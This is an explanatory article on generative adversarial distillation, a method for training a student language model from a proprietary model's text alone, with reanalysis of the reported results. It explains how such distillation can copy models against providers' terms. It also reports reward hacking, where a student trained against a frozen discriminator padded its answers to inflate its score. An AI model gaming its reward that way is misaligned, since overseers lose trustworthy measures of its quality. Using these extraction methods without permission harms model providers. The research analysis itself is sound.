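# Generative adversarial distillation (GAD): training a student model from a proprietary model's text alone

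## Learning from a model that returns only text: methods before November 2025

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) trains one language model to imitate another using only the other model's written answers. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research, introduced it in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. It matters to companies that sell access to models, because every customer receives written answers, and a method that extracts more from those answers makes a model easier to copy.

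### What a teacher's answers reveal

Distillation trains a student model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, to reproduce the behavior of a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and argued that a teacher's probabilities carry much more information than its answers. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and a student can learn from that ratio how the teacher generalizes. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

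A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and appends it to the text. In white-box distillation, the student's developer has access to the teacher's token probabilities or internal states. In black-box distillation, the developer has only the text. Distilling a proprietary model is usually black-box because customers reach the model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns a reply. The reply contains the tokens the model picked but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Distilling a model against its provider's terms or wishes is called unauthorized distillation, or a distillation attack. The term refers to the lack of permission rather than the technique, since a company compressing its own model can use the same training code.

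The standard black-box technique is sequence-level knowledge distillation, or SeqKD. The developer collects prompts, gets the teacher's answer to each, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −log q(y | x) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the student's probability. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write exactly what the teacher wrote.

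Kim and Rush (2016) derived this loss for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Matching the teacher's whole distribution over possible sentences would require a sum with exponentially many terms, so they replaced the distribution with the single best translation that a search could find. This was a crude approximation, since on German to English that translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

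SeqKD became the default for proprietary teachers because it needs only text and ordinary fine-tuning code. It also works when the two models split text into different tokens, which complicates methods that compare probabilities token by token. It is cheap as well. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, spent under $600 to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations generated with an OpenAI model. In their preliminary tests, the result behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), released later the same month, is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned for about $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Its advertised "90% of ChatGPT quality" came from a GPT-4-judged evaluation that its developers called "fun and non-scientific". Such scores warrant some suspicion because a student can pick up a teacher's style and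 confidence without its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues reported this in 2023, and Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* repeats it as a warning about SeqKD.

### How an early error compounds

The other weakness of SeqKD is that the student learns only to continue the teacher's text, but must continue its own when it generates. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens and sells a quarter of the pens. The teacher's solution calculates 12 × 15 = 180, takes a quarter of that to get 45, and concludes that 135 remain. A student trained on such solutions writes 170 in the first line. Every solution in its training data continued from a correct first line, so the student now has to continue a text unlike any it trained on. It may subtract a quarter of 180 from 170, or produce some other wrong number, and each new error makes the text less like the training data.

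Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. During training the student predicts the next token after the teacher's text, but in use it predicts the next token after its own. The problem is worst in long answers. Even if earlier errors didn't make later ones more likely, a student that gets each token right 99% of the time would complete 200 tokens without an error only about 13% of the time.

The obvious remedy is on-policy training, in which the student learns from its own answers, including any errors. This requires a way to grade those answers.

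### Two directions of KL divergence

Researchers with access to a teacher's probabilities had a grade ready to hand, and it came with a different objective from SeqKD's. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

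Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree. Forward KL averages over answers the teacher would give, so it heavily penalizes the student for almost never writing something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL averages over answers the student would give, so it heavily penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. Fine-tuning on answers sampled from the teacher, as SeqKD does, amounts to minimizing forward KL, because the term SeqKD leaves out does not depend on the student.

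The choice matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. For example, the teacher might answer a prompt with a formal letter about half the time and a casual note the other half, but almost never with a mixture of the two. The student may only be able to spread its answers over both styles and the mixtures between them, or settle on one style.

| | Formal | Muddle | Casual | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
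|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | | |
| Spread student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the spread student, which covers both of the teacher's peaks but writes something muddled a third of the time. Reverse KL favors the concentrated student, which almost never writes the casual note but nearly always writes something the teacher might have written. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same difference in *MiniLLM* by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The concentrated student's behavior generally seems preferable for a chatbot, though it reduces variety, and Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the best divergence depends on the task.

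### On-policy distillation with an open teacher

MiniLLM minimizes reverse KL directly. The student writes an answer, which is graded by log [p(y) / q(y)] using the teacher's probabilities for that answer. A reinforcement learning update then makes highly graded answers more likely. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student, Gu and colleagues found that MiniLLM beat SeqKD on all five test sets. On Dolly, for example, it scored 29.0 against 27.5, measured by word overlap with reference answers. It also reduced the extra error that builds up over a long answer because of exposure bias.

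Agarwal and colleagues developed a more general version, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which lets the user choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes itself. Their students were T5 models of 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, training only on the student's own text (fully on-policy) produced gains 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as those from older distillation methods, averaged over student sizes.

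Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that on-policy distillation requires less compute. It compares SeqKD to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and ordinary reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having every move of the novice's own game graded, because the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token in a single pass. The company started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had reached 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times the compute, but it extrapolated this from a 2-million-prompt run that it did not carry out.

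The post also calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns the text a high probability, but I would not rely on that term.

Gu and colleagues had already seen small students earn high scores from the teacher with degenerate text, such as repeated phrases. To suppress it, they had to mix some of the teacher's token choices into the sampling.

On-policy distillation has since spread. Fu, Huang and colleagues call it an increasingly common part of training after pretraining, citing reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, and LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to a training framework. All of these methods need p(y), the teacher's probability for a text that the student wrote, which an API that returns only text does not supply. The developer can buy the teacher's own answer to the same prompt, but that answer doesn't show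 how good the student's attempt was or where it went wrong. Anyone distilling a proprietary model was therefore left with SeqKD and its exposure bias.

### The parts GAD would combine

A way to compare two distributions without knowing the probabilities of either had existed since 2014. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that a sample x came from the real data. Their analogy was counterfeiters and police. The two networks play the game

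min over G, max over D: E[log D(real)] + E[log(1 − D(generated))]

where E denotes an average over samples. If the discriminator is as good as it can be, the generator's side of this game amounts to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The only inputs are samples from each side, which is all that a text-only teacher provides. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and practice is less tidy. Early in training the discriminator may reject everything so confidently that the generator gets almost no usable signal. If the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse onto a few outputs.

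Adversarial training is harder to apply to text than to images. An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel slightly, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) instead treated the discriminator's score as a reward. Their generator samples a whole sequence, the discriminator scores it, and a policy gradient update raises the log-probability of the sampled tokens in proportion to the reward, so no gradient has to pass through the tokens. To estimate the value of a token in mid-sentence, they had the generator finish the sentence several times and averaged the scores. They also had to pretrain the generator with ordinary likelihood training.

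Exposure bias also occurs, under another name, in imitation learning, which is often studied with robots and simulated bodies. Behavioral cloning, the counterpart of SeqKD, fits a learner to an expert's recorded actions one step at a time, and the learner's errors compound. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) considered a learner that has only recordings of the expert, cannot request more and receives no reward. They let the learner act, trained a discriminator to distinguish its behavior from the expert's, and used the discriminator's output as the training signal. This worked much better than competing methods on simulated physical control tasks. In 2024, *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* applied adversarial imitation to language model distillation, with a training objective based on the estimated long-run value of the teacher's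 choices.

GAD's discriminator uses a different loss from the one in the original game. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns scores into the odds of winning a paired comparison. If answers a and b have scores s(a) and s(b), the probability that a is preferred is

P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the Bradley-Terry loss is −log of that probability for whichever answer ought to win. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Developers commonly train reward models this way on pairs of answers that people have ranked. In GAD the teacher's answer is always the one that ought to win.

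The student's side needs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Chi and colleagues chose group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. For each prompt the student writes a group of N answers with rewards r₁ to r_N. The advantage of answer i, meaning how strongly the update pushes toward or away from it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

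Four answers with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to every reward would not change these advantages, because each reward is compared only with the others in its group. This suits a Bradley-Terry discriminator, whose loss depends only on the differences between scores for a prompt, so their overall level is arbitrary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when a group's rewards are nearly equal. When the rewards come from a learned discriminator, those differences could easily be noise.

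### Lion's earlier "adversarial distillation"

*Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method with a similar name, "adversarial distillation". It also needs only text, and was used to distill ChatGPT into LLaMA. In each round, the student first trains on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT then scores both models' answers to each prompt in a pool, and prompts where the teacher leads by at least one point count as hard. Finally, ChatGPT writes new prompts for the next round, half resembling the hard ones and half the easy ones. After three rounds, the training data had reached 70,000 examples, and the 13-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% higher than Vicuna in relative terms on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

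Lion is adversarial only in how it chooses prompts. The student's answers help determine which questions come next, but the student still trains by SeqKD on the teacher's answers. Lion trains no discriminator and does not use the referee's scores as a reward for the student. GAD keeps the prompts fixed and applies adversarial training to the answers. A second network trains alongside the student, and its score for each answer the student writes is the student's reward.

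## November 2025: how GAD works and what its authors measured

In GAD, the developer sends each training prompt to the teacher's API once and stores the answer. The rest of the training needs only two networks on the developer's own hardware, the student and a discriminator that starts as a copy of the student.

### The training loop

Ye, Dong and colleagues, who introduced GAD at Microsoft Research, build the discriminator by copying the student's weights and adding a small output layer that converts the network's internal state into a number. They take this number at the last token because a language model processes text from left to right, so only its final state can reflect the whole prompt and answer. Each answer y therefore gets a single score, D(y), which doesn't show how individual sentences affected it.

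Both networks first go through a warmup of one epoch (one pass through all the prompts). The student trains on the teacher's stored answers by SeqKD, while the discriminator trains to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Two epochs of adversarial training follow, in which each step has four parts:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. The discriminator scores them.
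3. A GRPO update makes the student more likely to write the answers that scored above their group's average, and less likely to write the others.
4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt. Each pair contains the teacher's stored answer and one of the student's.

Both updates come from a single objective. With G for the student, G(x) for an answer it samples to prompt x, and y* for the teacher's answer, it is

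max over G, min over D: E[−log σ(D(y*) − D(G(x)))]

The expression in brackets is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison that the teacher's answer ought to win. The discriminator lowers it by widening the gap between the two scores, and the student raises it by narrowing the gap. The student can only affect its own answer's score, so Ye and colleagues use that score as the reward:

Student: maximize E[D(G(x))]

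Discriminator: minimize E[−log σ(D(y*) − D(G(x)))]

Sampled tokens are discrete, so no gradient can pass from the score back through the text. The student therefore needs a policy gradient, as SeqGAN's generator did. GAD uses GRPO, which also limits the size of each update and applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the student.

### One step with numbers

As a small example, suppose the discriminator scores the teacher's answer 2.0 and four student answers 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.0. The student's scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.90.

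| Student answer | Score | Advantage | Discriminator loss | Downward push on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.0 | −0.28 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | −1.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The student's update raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers the probability of those in the fourth. It also raises the probability of the tokens in the second answer and lowers it for the third, but only a fifth as strongly. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so even a good sentence in the fourth answer becomes less likely. The teacher's score of 2.0 isn't used in this calculation, so the student would get the same update if the teacher's answer had scored 20.

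The discriminator's mean loss is about 0.21. Its update raises the teacher's score and lowers the scores of the student's answers by different amounts. The last column shows the slope of each pair's loss, 1 − σ(gap), which is largest where the student's score is closest to the teacher's. The update pushes the first answer's score down about eight times as hard as the fourth's, so the discriminator now gives the largest penalty to the answer that the student has just learned to write more often. If that answer scored well because it resembles the teacher's, the discriminator will have trouble telling the two apart and the score should hold up, but if it scored well because of some trick, the discriminator can use the trick to recognize the student's answer and lower its score.

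This arrangement has a weakness, because nothing in the discriminator's loss encourages it to give the student's answers different scores. If all four had scored 0.25, the loss would have fallen to 0.16, but GRPO would have had no score differences to use and the student would have learned nothing from the prompt. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that, for any given average score, the loss is lowest when the student's scores are all equal.

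### Setup and scores

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that ranked ninth on the Chatbot Arena text leaderboard at the time. Ye and colleagues collected its answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a filtered collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also released the answers, so other researchers can repeat the training without paying to query the teacher. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues reused the answers in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and counted 192,014 of them.

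The five students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. All had already been tuned to follow instructions. Training took about 2,400 steps of 256 prompts each, and the 14-billion-parameter student needed about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. The training budgets of GAD and SeqKD match only in the number of epochs, although Ye and colleagues describe them as identical. Unlike SeqKD, GAD requires the student to write about 3.2 million answers over two adversarial epochs while a second network of the same size trains beside it.

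For the main evaluation, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge score as 100 × S/(S+R), where S is the student's rating and R is the reference's. A score of 50 therefore means that the student's answer was rated equal to GPT-4o's, not the teacher's. The main test set was 500 held-back LMSYS prompts. Three other sets tested whether the gains carried over to prompts from different sources: 500 from Dolly, 252 from SelfInst and 80 from Vicuna. The table averages those three.

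| Model | LMSYS: before | SeqKD | GAD | Other sets: before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | | | 49.8 | | |

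GAD beat SeqKD for every student on every test set. On LMSYS, the margin was about 1.5 points for the Qwen students but only about half a point for the Llama students, which had gained around 3 points from SeqKD. The difference between the methods is clearer on the other three sets, where SeqKD barely helped the Qwen students and made the largest one slightly worse, while GAD improved all five students by at least 1.5 points. Ye and colleagues attribute this difference to reinforcement learning, which they argue generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

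Human annotators also preferred the GAD versions' answers to LMSYS prompts for the three students they evaluated. Ye and colleagues report that GAD beat SeqKD 52% to 8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 68% to 24% for the 14-billion one and 44% to 16% for the 8-billion Llama, with ties making up the rest. Against the undistilled models, the GAD versions won 68% to 28%, 56% to 16% and 60% to 12%, in the same order.

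The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or annotators, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, as 25 prompts per comparison would produce. If so, GAD had 41 wins, 12 losses and 22 ties against SeqKD across the three students. The sample is small, but the margin is too large to attribute to chance.

GAD also works when the teacher's weights are public but its tokens don't match the student's. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct teaching the two Llama students, GAD beat SeqKD in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the smaller student on SelfInst (47.3 against 47.6). The larger student did better on Dolly and SelfInst with this teacher than with GPT-5-Chat, scoring 49.9 and 50.5 rather than 48.8 and 49.5. The warmup used a higher learning rate in the Qwen run, which may be part of the reason. It's still strange that a much weaker teacher produced a better student, and this makes it unclear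 how well the judge score distinguishes among good answers.

### The claim of parity with GPT-5-Chat

The paper describes the 14-billion-parameter student as "comparable to its teacher" on the LMSYS test, where the student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. The evidence that GAD works better than SeqKD seems fairly good, but the evidence that the student matches its teacher is much weaker.

One problem is that the scale is narrow. If the reference answer gets an 8, then 51.7 corresponds to a rating of about 8.56 and 52.1 to about 8.70. The student's lead is a seventh of a point on GPT-4o's ten-point scale, and its lead over SeqKD is half a point. Ye and colleagues give no error bars for either lead.

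The scores on the other three sets can't establish that the student has caught up with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, because they barely separate the two even before distillation. GPT-5-Chat averages 49.8 on these sets, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen averages 49.5 before any distillation. On Vicuna, the undistilled Qwen scores higher than GPT-5-Chat, 50.0 to 49.9. After GAD, even the 7-billion-parameter student has a higher average than the teacher. Small open models from 2024 may really have been this close to GPT-5-Chat on everyday chat prompts, but it is much less likely that they were this close in ability.

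The choice of checkpoints also favored the student. Ye and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 50 steps, nearly 50 per run, and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. They mention no separate validation set. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. This matters less for the comparison with SeqKD, since they chose its checkpoints the same way, but the teacher had only one version, so its score was not inflated in this way.

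The GAD paper's judge, GPT-4o, may also be unreliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and measured agreement with the correct verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.309 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. GPT-4o could easily miss a confident error in a student's answer that the teacher would have avoided, and distilled students are known to sometimes copy style without accuracy. A test with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, would have helped, but the GAD paper contains none. Its human annotators also never compared a student with GPT-5-Chat.

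### Longer answers and reward hacking

A student that learns from a reward may learn to raise the reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Ye and colleagues tested whether updating the discriminator prevents this. They trained a student by SeqKD for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student with it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's.

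When the discriminator was updated alongside the student, they saw no such runaway growth. They report that GAD stayed stable over thousands of steps "with no sign of reward hacking", although the adversarial stage lasted only about 1,600 steps. The worked step above suggests why updating the discriminator helps. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding a trick indefinitely, but one that keeps training is trained on the new answers, labeled as the student's, and can learn to score them lower.

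The experiment is good evidence that updating the discriminator matters. Whether GAD avoided the problem entirely is less clear, because its students' answers also got longer:

| Average tokens on LMSYS | Before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

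The teacher averaged 329. The 14-billion-parameter student started slightly below that and ended a third above it. Ye and colleagues write that GAD "maintains the original model's length distribution". This is roughly true on the other three sets, where average length changed by less than 10% in 11 of 15 cases. But on LMSYS, the source of both the training prompts and the parity claim, it is wrong, since all five students' answers grew by between 11% and 36%. Checkpoints had to produce answers of acceptable length, which suggests that some failed to, although the paper doesn't say which ones or what the limit was.

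Length could have raised the scores, since the judge's instructions mention level of detail. It could also partly explain why SeqKD scored poorly on the other sets, where its students copied the teacher's brevity. On Dolly, SeqKD cut the largest student's answers from 202 tokens to 151, close to the teacher's 149. Brevity may lower a weaker model's scores more than GPT-5-Chat's.

Still, length probably doesn't explain all of GAD's advantage. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that GPT-4o was close to neutral toward padded answers, while several other judges favored them. GAD lengthened the LMSYS answers of both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 20%, yet its margin over SeqKD was 1.6 points for the Qwen and 0.6 for the Llama. Comparing answers of matched length would have been a more direct check.

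The extra length also shows that the student had not reached GAD's goal, however highly the judge rated its answers. GAD aims to make the student's answers indistinguishable from the teacher's, and a difference of a third in average length is a fairly obvious clue to which model wrote them.

### What the student copied

Ye and colleagues measured how many sequences of one to six words the 14-billion-parameter student's answers shared with the teacher's. The student had more overlap when trained with SeqKD than with GAD, but a lower judge score. They conclude that SeqKD leads the student to memorize local phrasing, while GAD captures the teacher's overall style.

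That may be right, but the measure is an F1 score, which falls when either text contains material the other lacks, so it also penalizes differences in length. Going by the average lengths, a longer GAD answer that reproduced every word of the teacher's would still score only about 0.86. The equivalent limit for SeqKD is about 0.98. So some of the gap in overlap would exist even if the two students were equally good at learning the teacher's phrasing.

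In a toy experiment, the teacher was a distribution over the digits 0 to 9 with several peaks, and the student was a single bell curve trained only on samples from the teacher. SeqKD spread the student over all the peaks and the gaps between them, while GAD concentrated it on one peak. Minimizing reverse KL has the same effect, but earlier on-policy methods needed the teacher's probabilities to do it. Ma and colleagues later derived the connection between GAD and reverse KL for an ideal discriminator. The experiment supports the account of how GAD differs from SeqKD, but it can't show that this difference caused the gains in full-size language models.

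### Which parts of the recipe matter

Ye and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time and trained the student again.

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | SeqKD | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | No student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| | No discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SeqKD | 47.5 | 46.2 |
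| | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Skipping the discriminator's warmup lowered scores the most and left the student slightly worse than SeqKD. An untrained discriminator gives little useful feedback, so the student barely improved after its own warmup. Without the student's warmup, its answers are so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator can tell them apart too easily. Skipping that warmup lowered the student's score by about a point on LMSYS but very little on the other sets.

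The choice of loss mattered nearly as much. The original adversarial networks used a cross-entropy loss, which classifies each answer separately as real or generated. Most of GAD's advantage over SeqKD disappeared with that loss. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't need a single standard that fits both a one-line factual question and a request for an essay.

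A larger discriminator didn't help either student, and it lowered the smaller one's score by about a point. Ye and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched. The result may instead be due to initialization, because a discriminator of a different size can't start from the student's weights. The experiment changes size and starting weights together, so their effects can't be separated.

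## February to October 2026: reruns, analysis and rival methods

Several groups trained their own GAD students during 2026. One of the first was Baseten, a company that sells AI training infrastructure. Its February post, *Distillation without the dark*, describes distilling GPT-5.2 into Qwen3-4B on about 20,000 examples, a tenth of the original number. To save compute, Baseten froze most of the discriminator during the adversarial stage and trained only the small output layer that produces the score. Answer length stayed stable, and GPT-4o scored the student above a version trained only with the warmup, but below the teacher. The post shows that the training loop works outside Microsoft, but it is weak evidence that GAD beats SeqKD. The warmup lasted about 100 steps and the adversarial stage 2,400, so the same amount of extra fine-tuning might also have helped.

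### Comparisons with SeqKD

Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, ran a fuller comparison in September. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the GPT-5-Chat answers that Microsoft had released, and used three open models as judges instead of GPT-4o. These are the judge scores, averaged over the four test sets:

| Judge | Qwen 7B: SeqKD | GAD | Llama 8B: SeqKD | GAD |
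|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 43.1 |

GAD scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. In the original paper, the Qwen student had a larger margin on LMSYS than the Llama student, but here two of the three judges gave the Llama the larger margin, so it is unclear which models benefit most.

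Cui and colleagues trained smaller students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, for one adversarial epoch instead of two. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD scored higher than SeqKD in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 42.6 on LMSYS after GAD and 43.0 after SeqKD.

They also reported win rates, meaning how often the judge rated an answer strictly above the reference answer. On LMSYS, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.4 after GAD, close to the teacher's 51.2, but it won only 25% of its comparisons with the reference, while the teacher won 53%. For the other three students, GAD produced fewer wins on LMSYS than SeqKD did. The score gap was also larger with a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which put the same Qwen student almost 10 points behind the teacher. These results make the original claim of parity with GPT-5-Chat look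 even weaker, although neither group retrained the 14-billion-parameter student on which it rests.

GAD did better with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 as the teacher. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen then won 42% of its LMSYS comparisons, against 25% after SeqKD.

Both groups were testing their own improvements to GAD, so they may have tuned plain GAD, the baseline they hoped to beat, less carefully. But they had no obvious reason to favor SeqKD over it. GAD's average advantage over SeqKD seems real, but it is small and may disappear for very small students.

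### Why the score carries the teacher's behavior

The discriminator only learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and it isn't obvious that this should teach the student anything. Ma and colleagues worked out the score an optimal discriminator would give.

Take one prompt and two possible answers, a and b. Let p be the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, and d the difference in scores, D(a) − D(b). The discriminator meets a pair in which the teacher wrote a and the student wrote b with probability p(a)q(b), and the opposite pair with probability p(b)q(a). Together these pairs contribute to its average loss

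−p(a)q(b) log σ(d) − p(b)q(a) log σ(−d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

eᵈ = p(a)q(b) / [p(b)q(a)]

d = log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)]

The same condition holds for every pair of answers, and one scoring rule satisfies all of them at once:

D*(y) = log [p(y)/q(y)] + c

The constant c is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when GRPO compares answers within a group. The remaining term is high for answers the teacher gives more often than the student does, and low for answers the student gives too often.

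In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal scores are log 4 for A and −log 4 for B, a gap of log 16, or about 2.77. The 16 is the ratio of the 64% of pairs in which the discriminator is given the teacher's A and the student's B to the 4% in which it is given the teacher's B and the student's A.

This reward also links GAD to the white-box methods. Suppose the discriminator stays fixed while the student makes a small change Δq to its probabilities. The average reward changes by

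Σ Δq(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

and the reverse KL divergence changes, to first order, by

Σ Δq(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] + Σ Δq(y)

The last sum is zero because probabilities add up to 1. A small step that raises the reward therefore lowers reverse KL by the same amount. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes the same equivalence for white-box training, where the developer computes the ratio from the teacher's probabilities instead of estimating it from text, as GAD does.

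Suppose the student in the example can adjust only its log-odds of answering A. One plain gradient step of size 1 raises its probability of A from 20% to 28%, and reverse KL falls from 0.83 to 0.63. If the student kept following the frozen scores, it would pass the teacher's 80% and eventually answer A every time, because those scores favor A by 2.77 whatever the student does. Updated scores would favor neither answer once the student reached 80%. This would explain why Ye and colleagues' student exploited the reward when they froze the discriminator.

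Real training only roughly matches this. The proof assumes a discriminator that can represent any scoring rule and has learned the average over all possible answers, whereas GAD stores one teacher answer per prompt. GRPO also divides by the spread of each group's rewards, so a prompt on which the student is nearly right can affect the update as much as one on which it is badly wrong.

### A reward that moves with the student

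The ideal score depends on the student's probabilities, so every update to the student changes the reward the discriminator should give. For example, if a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator then trains on refusals and gradually becomes worse at detecting invented facts, so the student can start producing them again.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, persistent negatives, is to keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from answers it has just written. In the two-answer example, if the pooled student answers are split evenly between A and B, the discriminator trains against student answers that are 35% A and 65% B. The ideal gap shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01, so the student's latest shift changes the reward less.

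This raised average judge scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, about as much as GAD had improved on SeqKD, and it helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. But the pool biases the reward, since the value 2.01 no longer matches reverse KL. Ma and colleagues prove that the reward becomes more accurate if the pool removes more noise than it adds bias, but they assume this condition without measuring it.

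### Rewards that are too similar

GAD's other weakness, shown in the earlier worked step, is that for a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when the student's scores are all equal. Cui and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. For a fixed teacher score t, the loss on a student answer with score s is log(1 + eˢ⁻ᵗ), a curve that bends upward. The average of such a curve over several points is at least its value at their average, so spreading the scores out can only raise the loss.

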